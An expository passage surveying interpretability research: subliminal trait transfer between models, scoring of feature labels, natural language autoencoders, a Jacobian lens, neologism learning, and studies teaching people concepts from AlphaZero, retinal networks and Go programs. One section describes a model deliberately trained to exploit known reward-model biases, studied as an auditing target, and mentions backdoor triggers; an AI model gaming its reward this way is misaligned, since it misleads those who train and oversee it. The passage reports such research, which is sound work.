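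Larger models show the same contrast. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000. The paper also cites earlier evidence that ordinary text carries hidden influence between different models more readily than numbers do.

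Skills can also pass between models this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student improved at counting letters after learning from a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. In one version, its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different model stayed at about 9.5%, no better than its control, although direct training on letter counting raised that model to 80.9%.

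Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank fine-tuning, which saves computation by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so low-rank training can't be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the surrounding text. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

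The effect may not require a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of purely random numbers. They estimated which numbers would push a model away from a chosen animal, such as the elephant, and had the model skip those numbers during training. This was enough to change the model's stated favorite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points. Someone who memorized one model's elephant numbers would therefore learn something about that model, but nothing about elephants that they could use elsewhere.

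## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words

In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers knew what the student had picked up because they had chosen the teacher's preference. Usually nobody knows in advance what a model's internal state contains, so researchers need a way to describe it. Several methods now produce verbalizations, which are ordinary-language descriptions of something represented inside a model. Each method comes with a test of how good a description is, but the tests are less demanding than they look.

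### Labels for neurons and features

The simplest approach is to label one neuron or sparse autoencoder feature at a time. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical procedure:

1. Record how active the feature is on each token (a word or part of a word) in thousands of short pieces of text.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the pieces that activate the feature most, and ask it when the feature is active. Its answer is the label.
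3. Give the label to a second model, along with five other pieces that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. Ask this model to guess the activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses another common score, the share of new texts for which a model correctly predicts from a feature's label whether the feature will be active.

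Labels for individual neurons tend to be poor predictors of the neurons' activity. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had labeled with GPT-4. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Guessing the neuron's average activity in each passage for every token in that passage would have scored 0.29.

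Good scores can also be misleading. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, a language model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit a feature's label. For features from a small GPT-2 model, these judgments were 83.8% accurate, giving equal weight to passages that activate the feature and passages that don't. Chen found that a rule that ignores the label and counts the marked tokens could reach 96.9%, because the website's software marks more tokens in passages where the feature is inactive (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9 where it is active). The rule requires the number of marks in inactive passages as an input, but a version that inferred this number from the marks still reached 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

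This makes 84% weak evidence for a label, though it doesn't show that the language models counted marks, and Chen did not find that the scores rank features in the wrong order. In a version of the test without these cues, one scoring model's guesses had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right label, and 0.01 when it was given another feature's label. The labels therefore carry some information, but much less than the original scores suggest.

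A label such as "mentions of bridges" implies both that the passages that activate the feature are about bridges and that passages about bridges activate it. Even an accurate score may test only the first part. To check the second, researchers can write new text that ought to activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on the usual test but which none of the new passages activated, although the way the passages began may explain three of these cases. It also reports features with low scores that people can interpret fairly easily, so a low score is weak evidence that a feature represents a concept only machines have.

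A label can also accurately describe when a feature is active without naming anything the model uses. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial languages whose exact grammar they knew. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one feature was active precisely when an expression needed one more part to be complete. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, forcing it to a high value should have made the model add one part and finish. But when given expressions that needed one, two, four and eight more parts, the model added the right number whether the researchers set the feature to its highest value, to zero or to the negative of its highest value. A feature for adjectives in simple English sentences had no visible effect either.

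Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature changed its model's answers, so some feature labels name causes of a model's output, though only an experiment can show which ones. Menon and colleagues also changed the training of their autoencoders to favor features that affect the output, and the resulting features were often both interpretable and effective.

Labels for an autoencoder's features describe only the part of a model's activations that the autoencoder captures. Menon and colleagues tested how much this leaves out by replacing models' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and letting the models continue. The original models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. With the best autoencoder settings, the share of valid strings stayed near 100% for arithmetic expressions but fell to 92% for simple English and 50% for matched brackets. With many other settings, it was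 close to zero. So even a perfect label for every feature could leave out something the model needs to write correctly.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A reader would have to combine many such labels to learn what a whole activation represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes the whole activation at once. It uses two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone.

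The verbalizer produces nonsense at first because it has never received an activation as input. Training therefore begins with snippets of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 writes what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each snippet, and both copies learn to match these summaries with the real activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer whenever its text helps the reconstructor come closer to the original activation.

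The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations lie an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the reconstructions lie an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give 1, and always guessing the mean would give 0. The summaries alone brought the fraction to about 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

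The method's 60–80% reconstruction score measures how much of a model's internal state a copy of that model can recover from words. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes reconstruction quality more broadly, as a measure of how much information survives translation into language, but a person reading the same words may not recover as much as the copy does.

The text could become a private code, because nothing in the training goal requires it to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes in their finished systems by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its parts and translating it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

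A more basic problem is that even a perfectly clear text can leave out the model's concept. Suppose an activation records whether an odd number of the attributes a, b and c are present, and the verbalizer writes "a and b are present, c is absent." The reconstructor, as a copy of the same model, can infer that the number is even and rebuild the activation exactly. A human reader would understand every word without learning that the model distinguishes odd from even, yet the text would get a perfect reconstruction score.

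Real verbalizers sometimes quote the model's input word for word, although they can't fit all of a long input into 500 tokens. The score can therefore be high even if the model has a good number of machine-only concepts.

The unexplained 20–40% is just as hard to interpret. Some of it may be noise that the model never uses. Some comes from stopping training early, since the explained fraction grew by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. The limit on length must also account for some of it. The rest might include concepts that have no words. Researchers could narrow this down by training a second pair of copies to exchange arbitrary symbols instead of readable text, with the same limit on length. If the second pair did no better, the need to use readable language would not be what limits the first pair.

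### Whether the descriptions are true

The verbalizer's output also includes false claims. When the model was reading a passage about Korean history, the output mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical work that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

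The researchers could check these claims against the passage. There is no such record of what the model suspects or intends, so they tested some claims of that kind by experiment. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit." The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house."

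Descriptions can also reveal what a list of features misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Sparse autoencoder features showed individual habits like this one but not what the habits had in common. The written descriptions sometimes identified these habits as known biases of reward models, and AI agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause without seeing the training data.

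That success depended on where the researchers looked. Descriptions of activations from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. A description covers one layer at one token, so a concept missing from it may still be present elsewhere in the model.

Better reconstruction doesn't always bring much more useful information. In one test of whether the descriptions contained known facts about a text, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may not contain the missing facts, the test may be noisy, or the facts may be hard for even a perfect verbalizer to put into words. They also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

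### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) separate internal states that can influence what a model says from the rest of its processing. According to Anthropic's summary, these states include both what the model is about to say and "what it could talk about, if asked."

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens to the model's later output after a tiny change to its activations. Write h_ℓ for the activations at layer ℓ and h_final for those at the last layer, from which the model computes a score for every word. The lens is the average

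J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over a thousand prompts, and over the current position and all later ones in each. Combining J_ℓ with the model's word scores gives one direction in activation space for each token in its vocabulary. Moving the activations in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

Because the lens averages effects across contexts, it keeps what generally prepares the model to use a word and drops what does so only in particular circumstances. Suppose that increasing one activation by a small unit raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, and lowers it by 1 in a third. The average effect is 1, so this activation counts toward the "spider" direction. Another activation raises the score by 6 in the first context, lowers it by 6 in the second and has no effect in the third. Its effects are larger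 but average zero, so it doesn't count toward the direction.

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a mixture of enough word directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, in positive amounts. The limit is usually 25, which is about the number they found active at once. J-space is the set of activations that these limited mixtures can produce. The J-space part of any activation is the closest such mixture, and the remainder lies outside J-space.

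The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, and the median was only 6–7% for activations recorded for a single concept, such as a country. But this small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item from a category and then named it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the item's representation for that of another item, such as rugby for soccer. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

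J-space also matters for reasoning that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8" without mentioning spiders, but "spider" appears in the lens. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changes the answer to "6." Over 90 questions of this type, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space at later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

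### What lies outside J-space

Even if at most a tenth of the variance in a model's internal state is in J-space, the findings suggest that the model can put some of the rest into words. In one experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, breaking its own lines in about the right place. It must have tracked the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46." Changing the forties to sixties in J-space changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

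A line's length is an ordinary human concept, and the model could report it when a question called for it. Here, a particular use of this shared concept was outside J-space. Similarly, a fluent typist may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard without moving their fingers. Most of the autoencoder features outside J-space also dealt with grammar and low-level bookkeeping, which linguists and programmers could probably describe even if the model can't.

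The lens also can't find every concept that has a name. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection," a trick that hides instructions in a model's input, shows up only as "prompt" and "injection." It lists words without showing how they fit together. In the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly unreadable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could express or whether the lens can't read them.

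A concept with no name might still appear in the lens as a group of words. After the model had read a list of eight animals, the lens showed many animal words, including some that were not on the list. Gurnee and colleagues think that together these words represented the category. Readers can recognize it because they know the word "animal", but a similar list for a machine-only concept would look like a jumble to them. Gurnee and colleagues report jumbled lists at some positions, and say that these may be noise, concepts without single-token names, or real content that nobody recognizes. The lens alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

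The two methods' figures, 60–80% and at most 10%, are compatible because the methods differ. A natural language autoencoder can use hundreds of words and a powerful reconstructor that draws inferences from them, while the J-space figure comes from adding up a few fixed directions. Neither figure measures the proportion of a model's concepts that people could express. The J-space experiments also show why variance is a poor measure of importance. If 6–7% of the variance can control what a model reports, the 20–40% that a written description loses could include something vital or nothing of interest.

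### Asking a model what a new word means

All these methods describe activations from outside. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead give a model a new word and ask the model what it means. This puts into practice the earlier proposal to coin words for communicating with machines. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as single-sentence answers, and collect answers that show it. The researchers used 700 questions with three answers each, and had a stronger model write the answers.
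2. Add a new word to the vocabulary of the model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word as input, starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word.
3. End each question with a request for an answer of the new kind, such as "Give me a ~short answer," where "~short" stands for the new word. Adjust the new embedding until the model tends to give the collected answers and not its usual ones. Everything else in the model stays frozen.
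4. Ask the model what the word means, either by requesting synonyms or with a twelve-question questionnaire. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turns the questionnaire answers into one long description.
5. Replace the new word with the synonym or description and see whether the model behaves in the same way. The researchers call this plug-in evaluation.

Because the model is frozen, the new word can only elicit what the model could already do, and the model never sees a definition of it. If the model describes the word correctly, the description must come from the effect of the embedding.

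Hewitt and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the collected answers each version closed. If the usual answer has 43 sentences and the collected answers have one each, an average of 22 sentences closes 50% of the gap. A figure above 100% means the model went further than the collected answers.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
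| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, which is surprising for a model with about 4 billion parameters. Single synonyms did much worse, even though the table shows the best of several for each concept. The first synonym the model offered closed only 25% of the gap on average.

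However, a description can score well in plug-in evaluation by having the right effect, even if it is inaccurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to respond with a random word or "a random string of characters," to refuse or to misspell things. This describes wrong answers poorly, since it leaves out cases such as a confident answer with a false date. It still closed 127% of the gap, because the judge, another language model, rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the examples.

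Gemini may also have contributed to the long descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, Gemini may have based the description just on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. If so, it describes behavior that an observer could see without asking Gemma anything.

### Machine-only synonyms

Some of the synonyms made little sense to the researchers but still worked. The earlier example of "lack," Gemma's synonym for the single-sentence word, came from an informal experiment. When the researchers asked the unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer," the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The collected answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so this one odd word closed

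(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65%

of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this style, Gemma named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate and more capable model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The name could mislead, because people and models share the concept of brevity. Only the link between "lack" and brevity seems specific to machines, much like the link between cats and certain numbers in subliminal learning. People might connect "lack" with brevity too, since someone asked for "a lack answer" might guess that something should be missing from it. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of what the word suggests, and a small survey would be a better test. Google developed both models, so the shared association may come from similar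 training.

Gemma also gave "record" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, but asking for "a record answer" did not shorten its answers. So the effect of "lack" is probably not just a reaction to odd phrasing.

Many of the other synonyms may come from the starting embedding rather than from training. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single," and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary," "lone," "isolated" and "single." The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate," and its synonyms were "exact," "precise," "accurate" and "identical." Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms depend on the starting word.

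### Concepts that people did not choose

People chose all seven concepts in the table and could have explained each in a sentence. The results therefore show that a model can often describe a shared concept it has learned from examples, but they don't show that it could describe a machine-only concept, for which its training data may contain no suitable words.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for Gemma that means an answer Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference answer. People can understand this definition, but they can't sort answers by it without running Gemini, just as someone who can't perceive attribute c can't apply the odd-number rule. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

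Gemma probably learned in part to be brief, since 63% of these answers also counted as short. But brevity can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked for likely answers that also contained many numbers, only 4% were short, yet the new words still produced likely answers more often than the examples did, by 24% to 11%. So a word can give people some control over a concept that they can't apply themselves. The researchers did not report asking Gemma to describe this word, so we don't know whether the model could explain the concept.

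A better test would start with a feature that affects a model's answers but that nobody has managed to label. Researchers could strengthen the feature, collect the resulting answers, train a new word on them and ask the model to describe what the word means. They would then check whether people who had not seen the answers could use the description to pick out new examples.

Even if the new word worked and the description failed, that would be weak evidence that the concept can't be put into words. Frequent use of "like" can be described in four words, "say 'like' a lot." The new word for this concept reproduced the behavior completely, but the model's long description closed only 32% of the gap and its best synonym only 5%.

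## Whether people can learn concepts from machines

People may be able to learn a machine's concept even if nobody can put it into words. Children learn to recognize dogs from examples, and few adults could give a good definition of a dog. Trying to teach people a machine's concept is also the most direct way to test whether the concept is alien.

Schut and colleagues ran this test with AlphaZero. They extracted candidate concepts from the program and kept those that seemed both useful and new. They then used solved chess positions to teach some of these to four grandmasters, without having to describe the concepts first.

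### Extracting a concept

AlphaZero searches ahead before each move and chooses one line (a sequence of moves and replies) over others. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could explain these choices.

They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z. The weights have to satisfy

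v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

at every step t, where z_t⁺ comes from the preferred line and z_t⁻ from a rejected one. The concept must therefore be at least as strong along the line that AlphaZero prefers. Some plans aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for these the inequality points the other way. Among all the weights that meet these conditions, a computer picks the list with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

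Suppose a layer has only three activations. At the first step, they are higher on the preferred line than on the rejected one by 2, 1 and −1. At the second step, the differences are 2, −1 and 1. The weights (1, 0, 0) put the preferred line ahead by 2 both times. The other two activations each favor the preferred line at one step and the rejected line at the other, so the concept doesn't need them. (The preferred line has to lead by some minimum amount, because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy every condition.)

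The real layers are much larger. Layer 19, one of the two that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 activations, so many lists of weights could fit one pair of lines by accident. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that follow the preferred line for a few moves before leaving it, so the weights had to meet more conditions. They also left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between the two lines might be arbitrary.

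To find advanced concepts, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo rating points, which means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They searched for concepts in positions where the two versions chose different moves.

### Checking that a concept is useful and new

This procedure produces many candidates, including familiar concepts and some that fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues first checked whether another program could learn each one:

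1. Find positions in which the concept's conditions hold, and divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a student. This was the latest saved version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions.
3. Train the student to imitate the final version's choices on the training set.
4. Measure how often the two agree on the test set.

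Students who had studied a concept's positions improved more on new examples of it than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 more training steps to reach the same level through self-play.

However, students who had studied positions selected for a concept also improved more on random positions than students who had studied random ones. The selected positions may be better chess lessons in general, so part of what the students learned was probably not specific to the concept.

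The second check tested whether a concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games, and recorded the activations. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce the whole set. For example, if one position's activations are the sum of two others', that position doesn't increase the rank.

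At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The difference was smaller at layer 23, the other layer searched, where the ranks were 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The positions themselves were about equally varied, since the ranks of the raw input were 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people.

To score an individual concept, they tried to rebuild its weights from the main directions in each collection:

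novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept if the error was higher with human games than with AlphaZero's games, however many directions they used. Even a small difference, such as 0.30 versus 0.29, would be enough.

This test is lenient because the concepts came from AlphaZero's games and would probably fit those games slightly better even if people knew them well. Running concepts from human games through the same procedure would show how large this advantage is. The score also measures only what appears in games, so it can miss things that players know. For example, a grandmaster may understand a type of position well but avoid it because it is stressful for both players.

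### Four grandmasters

The participants were four current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

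| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues gave the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, as if there had been 16. The difference hardly affects the result.

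One concept involved exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defense of Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White is better after this exchange, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

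In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn beside its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and later called the pawn move "not natural". After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster went from solving none of the concept's four puzzles to solving two of four.

It is hard to say exactly what the grandmaster learned. Schut and colleagues admit that their description may miss part of the concept and that the puzzles' common element isn't obvious. Their description also fits much of ordinary chess, so a player could not use it to sort positions as AlphaZero does. They also compared the concept's weights with those of concepts that people had labeled. This linked it to known concepts, such as control of space, and gives some idea of what it involves.

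They suspect that AlphaZero is new mainly in how it combines and applies familiar ideas. For example, it gives less weight than people do to the value of pieces, and it switches more easily from one side of the board to the other. A new combination can still be a machine-only concept if the machine can use it to recognize new positions that call for the same plan. But a grandmaster would probably learn it more easily than a concept with no familiar parts.

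### What the grandmasters' scores show

The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small given the counts. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were spread as evenly as possible, the standard error would be about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors, while the published error would make it about seven.

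The scores for individual concepts are much less informative. If a player solves two of eight puzzles by luck, both will be among the last four about 21% of the time. So a rise from none in the first four to two in the last four is weak evidence that the player learned that concept.

The five concepts that showed no improvement are equally weak evidence that some concepts can't be taught. Each concept was tested with four puzzles before the lessons and four after. Even if the lessons had raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50% for every concept, about a third of the concepts, or four or five of the 13, would still have shown no improvement. Schut and colleagues mention that some puzzles may have been harder than others and that the players may have overthought some of them.

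Each grandmaster also studied a different set of concepts. Three players studied three concepts each and one studied four, which accounts for all 13, so only one person tried to learn each concept. Kim's remark that some concepts were not learned by any of the grandmasters therefore means that, for each of those concepts, one player didn't improve after one short course.

A more serious problem is that the players may have learned a general habit, such as looking for stranger moves in every puzzle after seeing a dozen surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming could explain part of the gain, though they think it less likely in top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. When they taught the networks, they controlled for general learning by training some students on random positions, but they had no similar comparison for the grandmasters. They could have also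 tested each player on concepts that only other players had studied. If scores rose equally on those, the lessons would have taught a style of play, whereas a larger rise on the player's own concepts would be evidence of learning those concepts.

Scoring answers by agreement with AlphaZero also has drawbacks. A grandmaster who found a different but equally good move, or one chosen to trouble a tired opponent, would get no credit. A player could also match AlphaZero's first move for the wrong reason. Asking for the whole plan, or having the player play the position out against a strong program, would test understanding better.

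The study also cannot show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Schut and colleagues report that their choice of student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts and that the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves about 17 or 18 of every 1,000. The paper ties the 97.6% to the requirement that the student not already know the concept, and it doesn't report how many lessons failed, so the figure is not the proportion of concepts that could not be taught.

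The grandmasters therefore saw a small, favorable selection of concepts. The student networks were earlier versions of the teacher, so they already represented chess in much the same way. In the subliminal learning experiments, traits passed most easily between models with the same starting weights. A concept that AlphaZero can teach to an earlier version of itself may still be difficult for a person to learn.

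Even so, the study started from the machine's preferences and found something that appears to have helped people. In a summary of the journal version, Schut and colleagues fairly describe the trial as "preliminary" and the result as a proof of concept.

### Learning to see a difference in the eye

A study of retinal photographs avoids two of these problems, because the right answers don't depend on the machine's output and people started at chance accuracy. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which ophthalmologists had not known how to do. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used a network to work out how male and female eyes might differ in these photographs, then taught people the possible differences.

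The researchers first trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, then used two kinds of visualization to see what it might be responding to. One highlighted the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's output. The other altered photographs to raise the network's confidence score for male or female. In the more "male" versions, thick tubes resembling blood vessels appeared, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, became sharper.

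Delavari and colleagues did not take these pictures as an explanation of the network. They used them as a source of guesses, and wrote down 14 specific differences that might exist between men's and women's eyes. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine significant differences. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five held up. On average, men's eyes had:

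- a greater total length of blood vessels;
- more branches in the network of vessels;
- more points where vessels meet or end;
- more of the upper outer part of the retina covered by vessels;
- a darker area around the optic disc.

In the first round of measurements, of 100 photographs, men's optic discs were larger than women's by 0.71 standard deviations, a big difference. In the second round, of another 400, the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations and no longer significant. Anyone who had stopped after the first round would have taught people to look for a difference that may not exist.

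Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs looked at 100 pairs, each with one male and one female eye, and tried to pick the male one. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and repeated the 100-pair test. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the novices' from 52.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

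This study also had no untrained group, but this matters less than in the chess study because participants received no feedback during the tests. Repeating the tests would hardly have taught them which eyes were male, so the improvement must have come largely from the training.

Years of experience with retinal photographs gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill thought to take years to learn. Once researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and pointed it out, beginners performed about as well as professionals. In such cases, finding the feature is the hard part, and a machine can help with that even if it can't teach.

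The trained people did about as well as the network that had inspired the lessons. That network's AUC was 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so it would pick correctly in 66% and 73% of such pairs. But a network trained on nearly 1.8 million images has reached 0.97, so most of what the best networks can detect remains unexplained.

It is also unclear whether people learned the network's concept. Delavari and colleagues showed that the five differences exist in eyes, but not that the network relies on them. To find out, they could have altered photographs to add or remove vessel branches and checked whether the network's answers changed.

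The people may not have relied entirely on the five differences either. The differences are small. Men's eyes averaged 351 vessel branches and women's 335, but individuals varied by about 60, so the eye with more branches would be the man's in only about 58% of pairs. If all five differences were independent, combining them perfectly would identify the man's eye in about 65% of pairs, but they aren't independent, since an eye with more branches usually has more vessel length too. People who scored 66% therefore did slightly better than the five differences seem to allow. The test pairs may have shown larger differences than the 400 photographs did, or people may have picked up something from the 50 practice pairs that nobody had described.

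Feedback alone can teach people to see patterns in medical images. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, Hegdé (2020) used deep learning techniques to train people without a medical background to detect certain signs of cancer in mammograms. In the main experiment, participants received only the images and feedback on their answers. They became reliably better at the task, and their eye movements over the images also changed.

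Telling men's eyes from women's has little medical value, since doctors can look up a patient's sex. Finding signs of disease would be more useful. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) moves toward this by using a network trained to predict sex to look for ways in which diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, differs between men and women. The network predicted sex as well as or better than earlier networks trained on small collections of photographs. The paper suggests that the disease may add to the differences that already exist between healthy men's and women's eyes. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the network's score alone can't confirm it, because photographs from different collections can be easier or harder to classify by sex for other reasons.

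### Go players after AlphaGo

The chess and retinal studies lasted hours at most, but professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. For *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021.

They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program:

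quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's best move − winning chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. By this measure, the quality of professional play changed little from 1950 to 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and players gained access to other superhuman programs.

Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. This move tends to come later as records accumulate, because more openings have already been played, but after 2016–17 it started to come earlier.

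After superhuman programs appeared, moves that departed from all earlier games improved by about 1.11 points, while ordinary moves improved by about 0.60. Before the programs, such a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game, but afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points.

The simplest explanation is that players memorized the programs' moves, which would not require any new concepts. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

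- They left out the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
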